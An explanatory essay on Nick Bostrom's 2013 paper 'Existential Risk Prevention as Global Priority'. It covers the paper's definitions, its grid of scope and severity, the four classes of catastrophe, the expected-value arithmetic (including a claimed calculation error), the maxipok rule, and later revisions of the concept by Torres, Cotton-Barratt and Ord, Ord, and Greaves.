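# Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013): its claims and its reception

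## The concept from 2002 to 2013: definition, risk grid and four classes of catastrophe

An existential risk is a threat that could end humanity early or permanently destroy most of what humanity could become. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2002 paper and treated it most fully in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (*Global Policy*, February 2013, pp. 15–31). He was then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded at the University of Oxford in 2005. A 2011 version had a blunter title, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*. The 2013 paper clarifies the concept and then argues that reducing existential risk should be the dominant consideration whenever we act out of impersonal concern for humankind. This argument depends heavily on how Bostrom defines existential risk.

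Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people and a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody has an expected value of 100 lives saved.

By probability, Bostrom means roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that may house a hungry lion. If you cannot tell whether it does, and the expected harm of going in outweighs the expected benefit, you should stay out, even if the cave is in fact empty. A risk can therefore be real at one time and vanish later as people learn more. Bostrom's example from 2002 is the first atomic bomb test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk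 because, as far as anyone knew at the time, there was some chance of disaster.

### The 2002 version

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope (how many people are in danger), intensity (how badly each would suffer) and probability. Leaving probability aside, three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two of intensity (endurable and terminal) make six categories. A stolen car is a personal, endurable risk, and death in a car crash is a personal, terminal one. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, a category marked only with an X in the grid.

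The difference between "terminal" and "endurable" is whether recovery is possible, and the death toll matters only insofar as it affects recovery. A lifetime prison sentence or severe permanent brain damage is terminal, as death is, because the victim can no longer live anything like the life they hoped for. Even a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could be terminal for the cities it hit without being an existential risk.

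In words, an existential risk in 2002 was one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or else "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divided such outcomes into four classes, with names that play on T. S. Eliot's lines about how the world ends:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or by design.
- **Crunches:** human life goes on, but something permanently blocks its development into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and longer lives.
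- **Shrieks:** some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have gone or almost gone.

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by likelihood, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear holocaust second, the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in third, and asteroids near the bottom. A crunch might follow if a collapsed society found that its predecessors had used up the easily reached coal, oil and minerals. In one shriek, a single human mind is copied onto a computer and improves itself until it can stop everyone else from doing the same. The whimpers include conquest by aliens, which Bostrom was willing to leave to future generations.

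### The 2013 definition

The 2013 definition is longer and more careful. Under it, an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or else the "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. The event itself is an existential catastrophe, and the risk is the prospect that it will happen.

The 2013 definition adds the word "premature" to fix a small fault in the 2002 definition. Taken literally, the earlier wording covered any annihilation, even that of a civilisation that had flourished for as long as physics allowed. Bostrom did not want to count that case even in 2002, when he wrote that exhausting the universe's resources after astronomical stretches of time might be the best ending we can hope for. In the 2013 paper, an extinction is premature only if it comes before humanity reaches a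 level of capability called technological maturity.

Adding "desirable" changes the definition more. The earlier definition mentioned potential without qualification, which could include a species' potential for atrocity as well as for good. Desirability appeared only in the description of shrieks. In 2013 it is part of the general definition, so applying the second half of that definition requires some view about which futures are worth having. "Potential" remains imprecise. The philosopher Hilary Greaves later examined, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, whether the term is better defined by a loss of potential or a loss of expected value.

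Both definitions refer to Earth-originating intelligent life, so the 2013 paper mostly just makes explicit who counts as humanity. Bostrom says there that "humanity" means this and not the species *Homo sapiens*, and he takes "intelligent" to mean able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He reasons that the biological boundary of a species may not match anything we have reason to value. If our descendants evolved or re-engineered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people like us, that would not in itself be a catastrophe, and it might be very good. He even suggests that permanently ruling out such a transformation could be an existential catastrophe. Readers who want to preserve human nature will disagree with the paper here, well before it reaches any calculations.

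### The grid of scope and severity

Ageing was hard to place in the six-cell grid of 2002. It does not close off the future, because a later generation might find a cure. But it kills everyone who lives long enough, so it appears both global and terminal, and the grid classed any such risk as existential.

Bostrom dealt with this in a 2006 talk, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) posted the next year as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007). The talk's grid adds a level of scope, "transgenerational", and a level of intensity, "imperceptible". Ageing stays at the global level because it could still be solved later if it isn't solved now. The loss of one beetle species goes into the transgenerational, imperceptible cell because hardly anyone would notice it but it is permanent. Existential risks move up to the cell that is both transgenerational and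 terminal. Torres (2015) reports in *A New Typology of Risks* that Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used the same pair of terms in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

The 2013 grid splits the top level again, into trans-generational risks, which affect humanity for numerous generations, and pan-generational risks, which affect all, or almost all, future generations. It also renames "intensity" as "severity" and "terminal" as "crushing". A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life, an endurable harm is significant but does not completely ruin quality of life, and an imperceptible harm is barely noticeable. Bostrom fills the cells as follows.

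| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | **X** |
| Trans-generational | Biodiversity reduced by one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
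| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

The 2002 grid counted recovery as part of intensity, while the 2013 grid puts how bad things get on one axis and how far into the future the damage reaches on the other. The tyranny in the right-hand column shows the difference. In 2002 a ten-year global Reich was "endurable" because humanity would recover. In 2013 a short-lived global tyranny is classed as crushing, which is surely how its victims would see it. Its scope stays at the global level because it is brief.

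For any fixed probability, risks become more serious towards the upper right of the grid. The figure leaves out probability, which would need a third axis. A block of cells is labelled "global catastrophic risk", and X is the corner of that block where the damage is both crushing and pan-generational.

Bostrom marks in brackets how each axis could continue, so existential risks are, strictly, *at least* pan-generational in scope and *at least* crushing in severity. The scope beyond pan-generational is "cosmic", meaning that the whole region of the universe we could ever affect would lose its capacity to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. The severity beyond crushing is "hellish", for conditions much worse than death, which some theories of value allow for. A footnote introduces both categories and sets them aside.

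The grid also fits somewhat awkwardly with the classes of catastrophe it is supposed to contain. "Crushing" involves death or a reduction in quality of life. Yet one of the catastrophes in the 2013 paper is a civilisation that settles permanently at a level somewhat above our own, where nobody need die early or live worse than people do today. That future belongs in cell X only if the reduction is measured against the lives people could otherwise have had. Bostrom places it there, so this must be the intended reading, and it is a much more demanding standard than the car crashes and recessions lower down the grid suggest.

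### Technological maturity and the four classes

Bostrom defines the 2013 classes in terms of technological maturity, which replaces the 2002 concept of posthumanity. A civilisation is technologically mature when its capabilities give it close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Such a civilisation could presumably colonise space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run emulations of whole human brains or wholly artificial minds of superhuman intelligence. It need not do any of this to count as mature, so long as it could develop and deploy the technology quickly and easily.

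This makes the classification cleaner than the old one. Humanity either dies out before maturity (human extinction), survives without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reaches it in a badly flawed way (flawed realisation), or reaches it in good condition but later loses everything (subsequent ruination). A slow dying-out before posthumanity now counts as extinction, whereas it did not clearly fit any class in 2002, since bangs were sudden and crunches required survivors.

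**Human extinction.** Bostrom thinks it far from certain that another intelligent species would evolve to replace us in the billion or so years that Earth may stay habitable, and less likely if the same disaster also killed the great apes. A successor also might not care about anything we have reason to value, so intelligence, though perhaps necessary for a good future, is not enough for one.

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom counts all premature extinctions as existential catastrophes, including any that some theory of value would judge relatively benign. He expects most existential catastrophes to be bad all things considered, but the definition does not require this. One could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. This reverses his position of 2002, when he considered the possibility that it really is better not to exist, as Silenus told King Midas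 in the Greek myth. He wrote that in that case a voluntary end to the species should not count as an existential disaster. Under the newer definition, people can agree on whether an extinction is an existential catastrophe without first agreeing on whether life is worth living, but calling it one no longer establishes, by itself, that there is a reason to prevent it.

**Permanent stagnation** has three subclasses. In an *unrecovered collapse*, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. Survivors would be expected to rebuild eventually, so a convincing scenario has to explain why they do not. Bostrom suggests that the disaster might destroy a resource needed for recovery, that the human gene pool might degenerate irreversibly, or that someone might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation and nobody could erase the knowledge.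 In *plateauing*, progress levels off far below maturity. A stable world regime might block further change and use ubiquitous surveillance and drugs that act on the brain to make itself impossible to overthrow.

The remaining subclass, *recurrent collapse*, is a long cycle of ruin and rebuilding that ends in extinction without humanity ever having reached maturity. Bostrom doubts that such a cycle could last. Its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down global civilisation every time but never strong enough to kill everyone, and it would have to recur however much each new civilisation had learned from the last one's failure. Humanity is now between the minimum technology it needs to survive and full maturity, and the longer the cycle continues, the more chances there are to leave that band, either by reaching maturity or by going extinct. If, for illustration, each cycle had a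 one-in-ten chance of breaking the pattern, the probability that it would survive fifty cycles would be 0.9 to the power of 50, or about half of one per cent. The same reasoning about time applies to plateaus.

Bostrom adds a more speculative doubt. If many cycles of similar size were normal, it would be odd for us to find ourselves in the first.

Bostrom counts stagnation as a catastrophe even if life remains pleasant. This class would include a peaceful, comfortable civilisation that never reached maturity and lasted until the sun made Earth uninhabitable. He argues that humanity's future could be astronomically long, so a persistent failure to use resources well would add up to an enormous loss. A stagnant civilisation might also be unable to leave Earth in time.

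In a **flawed realisation**, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that only a small part of the achievable value can come about, and "irremediably" means that no feasible later effort could correct the flaw.

In an *unconsummated realisation*, humanity has the technology but fails to put it to good use. Bostrom's main example is a future in which machine intelligence has replaced biological intelligence but the machines are not conscious. Such a world might be very rich and capable, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it. In less extreme versions, there is some consciousness but far too little, or vast numbers of minds are much less happy than they could have been, or the minds are happy but their world lacks something else essential.

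In an *ephemeral realisation*, humanity uses the technology well at first, but the way it is organised leads to later decay. Humanity might split into factions at the moment of technological maturity and lose its last good chance to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Without global coordination, the future could then be gradually ruined by war, harmful competition among machine intelligences, or a race to colonise space won by those who burn up the most resources to get there first. Bostrom classed these slow declines as "whimpers" in 2002, but in 2013 he places them under flawed realisation because the fault is already present when humanity reaches maturity.

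Judging whether a realisation is flawed requires looking very far ahead. A civilisation that has just matured controls one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings. Because it cannot expand faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1 per cent of the resources it could eventually obtain. How efficiently it uses those resources later matters far more than how well it does at the start. Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context.

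In **subsequent ruination**, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later events permanently ruin them, perhaps because of hostile aliens or, if we live in a simulation, whoever runs it. Bostrom includes this class for completeness. We can now affect what happens after maturity only by getting humanity there in good condition, which already means avoiding the other three classes, so this one calls for no separate action today. It still matters for calculation, because the value of avoiding an earlier catastrophe depends on how likely the future is to go well afterwards.

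Bostrom suspects that ruination is unlikely. A civilisation spread over many self-sustaining colonies could survive a disaster on one planet, few dangerous technologies would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could anticipate threats. He counts the heat death of the universe as an "existential success", not ruination, provided humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential.

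### Where value judgements come in

Human extinction and permanent stagnation are descriptive classes, since an observer with enough information could tell whether either had happened without holding any view about what is good. Identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination requires a standard of value, because the observer must judge whether a mature civilisation has wasted its prospects. Bostrom accepts that this makes existential risk partly an evaluative notion. He compares it with "democracy", since anyone can see that a jar of sterile pebbles is not a democracy, but classifying some real governments requires a normative judgement.

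Few people would call it a success if a small population lived miserably in a wrecked ecosystem with great technology lying unused. There would be less agreement about a mature civilisation that never helped wild animals. If relieving their suffering is an important value, that civilisation could be a flawed realisation, however happy its citizens. Bostrom observed in the 2002 paper that if "desirable" means desirable for the people now alive, even a smooth eighty-year transition to a fully developed posthuman world would be an existential disaster, since almost everyone alive today would miss it unless medicine learned to extend or suspend life. By the 2013 standard, taking eighty years would be insignificant.

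Bostrom handles this uncertainty by returning to the reasoning about the cave. If we are unsure whether an outcome would be bad, but sure that it would not be good, we have reason to avoid it. An existential risk can therefore exist even when everyone knows exactly what will happen, because they may be wrong about whether it is worth having. Bostrom gives the example of a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, one serious existential risk would remain, which is that humanity might choose badly.

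## The paper's argument in 2013: expected value, the maxipok rule and policy advice

To show that existential risk should come first, Bostrom has to say how bad an existential catastrophe would be, and that depends on what one values. He works with a simplified version of one family of moral theories, without trying to settle which theory is right. He assumes that people's lives usually have significant positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life of a given length and quality is worth the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person already exists.

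The assumption about timing rules out discounting people's welfare just because they live later. It also rules out the view that we have reason to help people who will exist anyway, but none to bring more happy people into existence. If we instead discounted welfare by 1 per cent a year, a billion years of steady population would count for about as much as one undiscounted century, and the paper's estimates of the future's value would no longer be enormous.

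### What a catastrophe would cost

The two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on Bostrom's chart of world population over the past century. An existential catastrophe could reduce the population far more, but he thinks the main reason it would be especially bad is that it would destroy the future.

Bostrom supports this with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. In a population of seven billion, roughly that of 2013, the 99 per cent war would kill 6.93 billion people. Killing the remaining 70 million would also prevent the lives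 of everyone who would have been born later. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history were one day, less than a second of it would have passed. The comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99 per cent war would eventually recover. If they never did, that war would also be an existential catastrophe.

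Bostrom had already applied this way of counting to technological progress in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). While humanity stays on Earth, the energy of other stars goes unused, and the lives it could support are never lived. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, therefore has a reason to hurry into space, but Bostrom argued that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

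### The calculation

The smallest of Bostrom's 2013 estimates assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. If a billion people live on Earth at a time for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. The other estimates are for a civilisation that spreads as far through the universe as it can.

| Who lives, and where | Years of life | Lives of 100 years |
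|---|---|---|
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Biological humans across the accessible universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² |
| Emulated human brains across the accessible universe | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² |

Bostrom's estimate for biological humans in space assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. His estimate for emulations assumes that computers drawing on a star's energy could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that a human brain needs 10¹⁷. He presents both totals as lower bounds. He admits that some of the inputs are debatable, but points out that the totals would still be astronomical if those inputs changed by a few powers of ten.

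Even if humanity never leaves Earth, reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) has an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

The calculation for emulated brains is more extreme, and the answer in the paper is wrong. Bostrom starts from 10⁵² lives, gives that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and supposes a reduction in risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

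10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

This is 10²¹ times a billion lives. The paper prints a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰ lives, which by my calculation is too low by a factor of ten billion. Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, had already found the same error in a thread called *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether Bostrom meant the old British billion, a million million. Even then the figures would not match, since the calculated gain would be 10²⁴ lives and the printed answer 10²⁶.

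Bostrom also makes a smaller error when he equates 10⁵⁴ years of emulated life with 10⁷¹ computer operations, which is the figure for 10⁵⁴ seconds. The correct number is about 3 × 10⁷⁸. Neither error weakens the conclusion, because Bostrom does not use the number of operations to calculate value and the correct number of lives is larger than the printed one.

A more serious difficulty is that both calculations assume that a small reduction in risk raises the chance of getting the whole future by the same amount. The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked this assumption. The calculations also don't show how to find an action that reduces risk by 10⁻⁸, or how to tell whether it has worked.

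Bostrom also thinks that saving a billion lives would raise or lower existential risk, and that this side effect would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, a change in risk of one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point equals a billion lives. So if saving those people made an existential catastrophe even very slightly more likely, this calculation could be a reason not to save them.

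### How likely a catastrophe is

The argument would have little practical use if existential risk were very small. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and he warns that these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. In 2002 he thought it would be misguided to estimate the risk at less than 25 per cent, although he did not limit that figure to a particular period.

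The best-known number comes from an informal poll in which Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at a conference in Oxford to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The median answer for human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. By cause, the medians were 5 per cent each for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology and for superintelligent AI, 4 per cent for all wars together, 2 per cent for the worst engineered pandemic and 0.05 per cent for the worst natural pandemic.

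Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking these results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they expected cognitive biases to have affected the rest. People who go to a conference on global catastrophe are also probably more worried about it than most. But the 19 per cent covers only extinction, not futures in which humanity survives but stagnates or goes badly wrong.

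Bostrom also cites the British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006), which used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century. But this figure was an assumption for discounting future welfare, not a forecast of extinction, so it adds little support.

Bostrom makes a better case for expecting most of this century's existential risk to come from technologies such as advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence. Humanity has survived asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to wipe us out in the next hundred. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if we had not survived. Even so, we have no comparable record of surviving the new technologies. Bostrom accepts that no rigorous method can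 give their dangers a precise probability.

A scientific analysis that puts a risk close to zero may not be very reassuring either, because the analysis itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out using the safety of particle colliders as their test case. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

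Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported number, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

The chance that an analysis is seriously flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but if the reported risk is almost zero, the true risk can't be much lower. Independent arguments for safety can reduce the problem. The possibility of error hardly matters for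 risks that are already large, so it doesn't support an estimate of 10 or 20 per cent. Bostrom can use the argument to show that we should not dismiss a catastrophe merely because it is almost impossible according to one analysis.

### Tiny probabilities and maxipok

In note 10, Bostrom admits that theories that add up value have unresolved problems with infinite values and extremely small chances. If the universe already contains infinite value, adding a finite amount leaves the total unchanged, so it is unclear how to compare actions. His 2009 article *Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the problem of small chances. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a vast reward in return. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

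*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how society assesses risk, dismisses this objection in the case of AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Someone who accepts Bostrom's figure of 10 to 20 per cent can reply in the same way. But this reply does not cover a reduction in risk of 10⁻²⁰, or a donor whose gift has only a minute chance of making any difference. Correcting the slip in Bostrom's arithmetic strengthens the objection slightly, because an even larger reward then depends on the same tiny chance.

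Bostrom uses the size of the stakes to argue for a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If nearly all the value we can affect lies in the distant future, the action that best protects that future will usually have the highest expected value, so we can choose it without working out the value of every possible future. The rule does not distinguish between an adequate future and a superb one, which later critics questioned.

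Bostrom had stated almost the same rule in 2002. In both versions he calls it a rule of thumb without absolute validity, because there are other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. In 2013 he narrowed the rule from moral action to "impersonal" moral action, where someone is trying to benefit humankind as a whole. It leaves open how much of our effort should go to humankind and how much to our own families or promises. He meant it to direct altruism, which he thinks is too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects".

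Maxipok favours reducing existential risk, unlike maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. We can never eliminate existential risk. Bostrom's example is a collapse of the vacuum of space that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and might reach us at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever we do, so under maximin we should choose whatever would be best if extinction were near. "Maximin thus implies that we ought all to start partying", Bostrom writes.

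### Support from other moral views

Bostrom also gives non-utilitarian reasons for preventing existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, reviewing Parfit's book in 1989, based our concern for the future on loyalty to a project shared across generations, including the search for knowledge, the hope for a more just society and the lives of our grandchildren. An existential catastrophe would end that project or drastically reduce it. Bostrom adds that it would frustrate many strong preferences and violate a duty to pass on what we have inherited. He also suggests that God might be displeased if we destroyed His creation, and that most people would probably favour preventing such a catastrophe on reflection.

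These arguments make existential risk important, but the claim that reducing it should come before almost everything else still depends on the assumptions about adding up lives. Adams's loyalty to the human project, for example, does not become 10³⁶ times stronger if the future holds 10⁵² lives instead of 10¹⁶. Bostrom accepts that the priority of reducing existential risk varies between moral theories, and he cites the philosopher James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity dies out, provided it is not too soon.

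Bostrom makes an argument from moral uncertainty that doesn't depend on large numbers. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, or unable even to imagine the best possible futures, so we should keep our options open and try to get better at judging them. He wants humanity to gain much better judgement, coordination and technology without corrupting its values. An existential catastrophe would end our chance to find out what we should want. But the argument assumes that our descendants would probably use their power wisely.

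### From a sustainable state to a sustainable trajectory

A box at the start of the paper gives Bostrom's policy advice in six points:

- The concept of existential risk can give focus to long-term global efforts and to work on sustainability.
- The biggest existential risks come from human activity and involve potential future technologies.
- There is a moral case that reducing existential risk is strictly more important than any other global public good.
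- Sustainability should mean aiming for a sustainable trajectory, not a sustainable state.
- We can already reduce some small risks, either directly, as with asteroids, or by building resilience and reserves. It is more important to build the capacity to handle the larger risks expected later this century, which will require collective wisdom, foresight about technology and, when necessary, strong global coordination.
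- Perhaps the most cost-effective step today is to fund research on a wide range of existential risks and possible responses.

The advice to fund research would also have benefited Bostrom's own institute. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that researchers always say their field needs more research, but insisted that it was true in this case. His advice in 2002 was more specific and more aggressive. He wanted to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. He also argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that insisted on developing a technology likely to destroy everyone, whereas the 2013 box does not mention force.

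Bostrom explains his idea of sustainability with a rocket. The rocket is in a fairly sustainable state on the launch pad, and would be in another if it were coasting through space. In mid-air its state is unsustainable, because it will soon run out of fuel. Burning just enough fuel to hover would only delay the crash, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. Bostrom thinks humanity is like the rocket in mid-air, and that its best hope is to reach technological maturity safely. He admits that the analogy is limited, because engineers can work out how fast a rocket should burn its fuel, but nobody knows how to minimise existential risk.

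Faster technological progress is not always better, because some technologies may be fatal if they arrive before we have enough wisdom and coordination to handle them. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. If we keep drawing, we may eventually pull out a black ball, which represents an invention that is easy to make, causes enormous harm and allows no effective defence. In a large enough population, somebody would use it. Nuclear weapons could have been such an invention, but they need fissile material that is rare and expensive to produce.

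Bostrom warns in a note that a system strong enough to provide the obvious protection, by watching everyone or suppressing dangerous knowledge, would itself risk permanent stagnation or a flawed realisation under a repressive regime.

### Why so little was being done

Existential safety is neglected partly because it is a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's share does not reduce anyone else's. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays for them receives only a small part of the benefit. Bostrom points out that even a world government would have this problem, since most of the people who would benefit have not been born. They would pay us enormous sums to be more careful if they could.

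Existential risks are also harder to address because our feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, a failing known as scope insensitivity. Bostrom quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people who would never hurt a child may respond to the idea of extinction by wondering whether humanity deserves to survive. We also cannot learn from our failures, as we do with plane crashes, when we may not recover from the first one. One state with a space programme could build a defence against asteroids, but some dangers require every country to cooperate, because a single defector could undo an agreement to give up a dangerous technology.

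To show how little academics had studied the subject, Bostrom searched the database Scopus in August 2012 and charted the number of papers on "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction". Human extinction had the fewest. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, repeated the comparison in February 2019 with Google Scholar results since 2018. It found 1,830 results for dung beetles and 449 for human extinction, or 940 when the search also included "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk".

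Such counts miss work that uses other words, and Bostrom acknowledges a large literature on individual dangers. They also don't measure government spending. But the field was small. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found only about 10 documents on global catastrophic or existential risk from 2010, and more than 150 from 2023. Their search returned 3,437 documents in total, including some that mention the terms only in passing or use them in another sense. For comparison, Hemmings, Evans and Andrew collected 4,145 peer-reviewed articles on dung beetles from 1930 to 2024 for *Spatial and temporal trends in dung beetle research*.

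Bostrom thought more concern about existential risk might not make the world safer. More money might go to minor risks that are easy to study within established disciplines. Politicians could also exploit alarm about speculative dangers to justify aggression, expensive and oppressive security agencies, or limits on the civil liberties that "keep societies free and sane". He thought clumsy attempts at prevention could easily increase existential risk overall. In a note, he suggested keeping the total amount of fear roughly constant, so that people who worry more about existential risk worry less about smaller dangers, such as a terrorist attack that kills a few thousand people.

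## After 2013: revised definitions, official use and objections to the framework

Philosophers began proposing changes to Bostrom's definition within two years. They mostly agreed that some futures would be about as bad as extinction, but the words "permanent" and "potential" proved hard to apply.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objected to both "permanently" and "potential" in the 2002 definition. If civilisation lay in ruins for a billion years and then recovered, the damage would not have been permanent, so strictly speaking no existential catastrophe would have happened. The meaning of "potential" depends on what one hopes for. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to outgrow human biology, will look for ever greater capability. An anarcho-primitivist may think humanity can reach its full potential only by going back to hunting and gathering.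 Torres also imagined a society of superintelligent minds, all copied from one religious extremist, that kills every human being and then flourishes across the cosmos. The definition may not count this as a catastrophe, because those minds are themselves Earth-originating intelligent life.

The word "desirable", which Bostrom added in 2013, partly addresses the case of the murderous minds, since we can say that their civilisation is not one we wanted. It doesn't address the case of the anarcho-primitivist, who desires something else, and it doesn't change what "permanent" means.

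### From potential to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested the 2013 definition on a case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. They argued that if the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the definition misses the kind of event we should be trying to avoid. But if it is one and humanity does escape, the loss of potential was not permanent, as the definition requires it to be. They concluded that potential is a matter of degree, and defined an existential catastrophe as any event that destroys a large share of the future's expected value.

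Suppose a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe whatever happens later. If humanity escapes, expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life may have been an early example. Bostrom's definition compares us with the best we could achieve, so it counts missing a great opportunity as a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it more natural to say that a lifeless planet never had its eucatastrophe than that it has suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

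They also accept that losing the chance of escape later would be a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value would be lost. That is a little odd, since the first event removes 99 points and the second removes one. This classification also requires life under the regime to be worth almost nothing. If the chance of escape is 1 per cent, losing it destroys more than half of the remaining expected value only if the future under the regime is worth less than about 1 per cent of a free one.

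In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord returned to a definition based on potential, describing an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He estimated a one in six chance of such a catastrophe over the next century. His three classes of catastrophe correspond only roughly to Bostrom's four.

| Ord (2020) | Nearest equivalents in Bostrom (2013) |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Human extinction |
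| Unrecoverable collapse | Unrecovered collapse and, less exactly, recurrent collapse, both forms of permanent stagnation |
| Unrecoverable dystopia | Plateauing, also a form of permanent stagnation; most flawed realisations |

Bostrom sorts catastrophes by whether they strike before, at or after technological maturity. Ord sorts them by what remains afterwards: nobody, survivors who cannot rebuild, or a civilisation trapped in a terrible form. Subsequent ruination therefore has no separate class in Ord's scheme and could fall under any of the three. A world of unconscious machines, which Bostrom treats as a flawed realisation, could count as extinction for Ord because no people would be left. Ord's dystopias include some that their inhabitants want, such as a world that gives up all further technological progress, so Bostrom's pleasant but stagnant civilisation could count as one.

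Greaves set out the options in a 2023 working paper, which the philosophy journal *The Monist* published in 2024. One is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that actually destroys most of the value of humanity's future. But then people living under a new world dictatorship couldn't be sure whether a catastrophe had occurred until they knew how long the dictatorship would last. Small acts could also count, since helping someone across a road might slightly change who is later born and so lead to a permanent tyranny a century later. Greaves finds it a bit strange to call such an act an existential catastrophe, but she doesn't think doing so would lead to bad advice.

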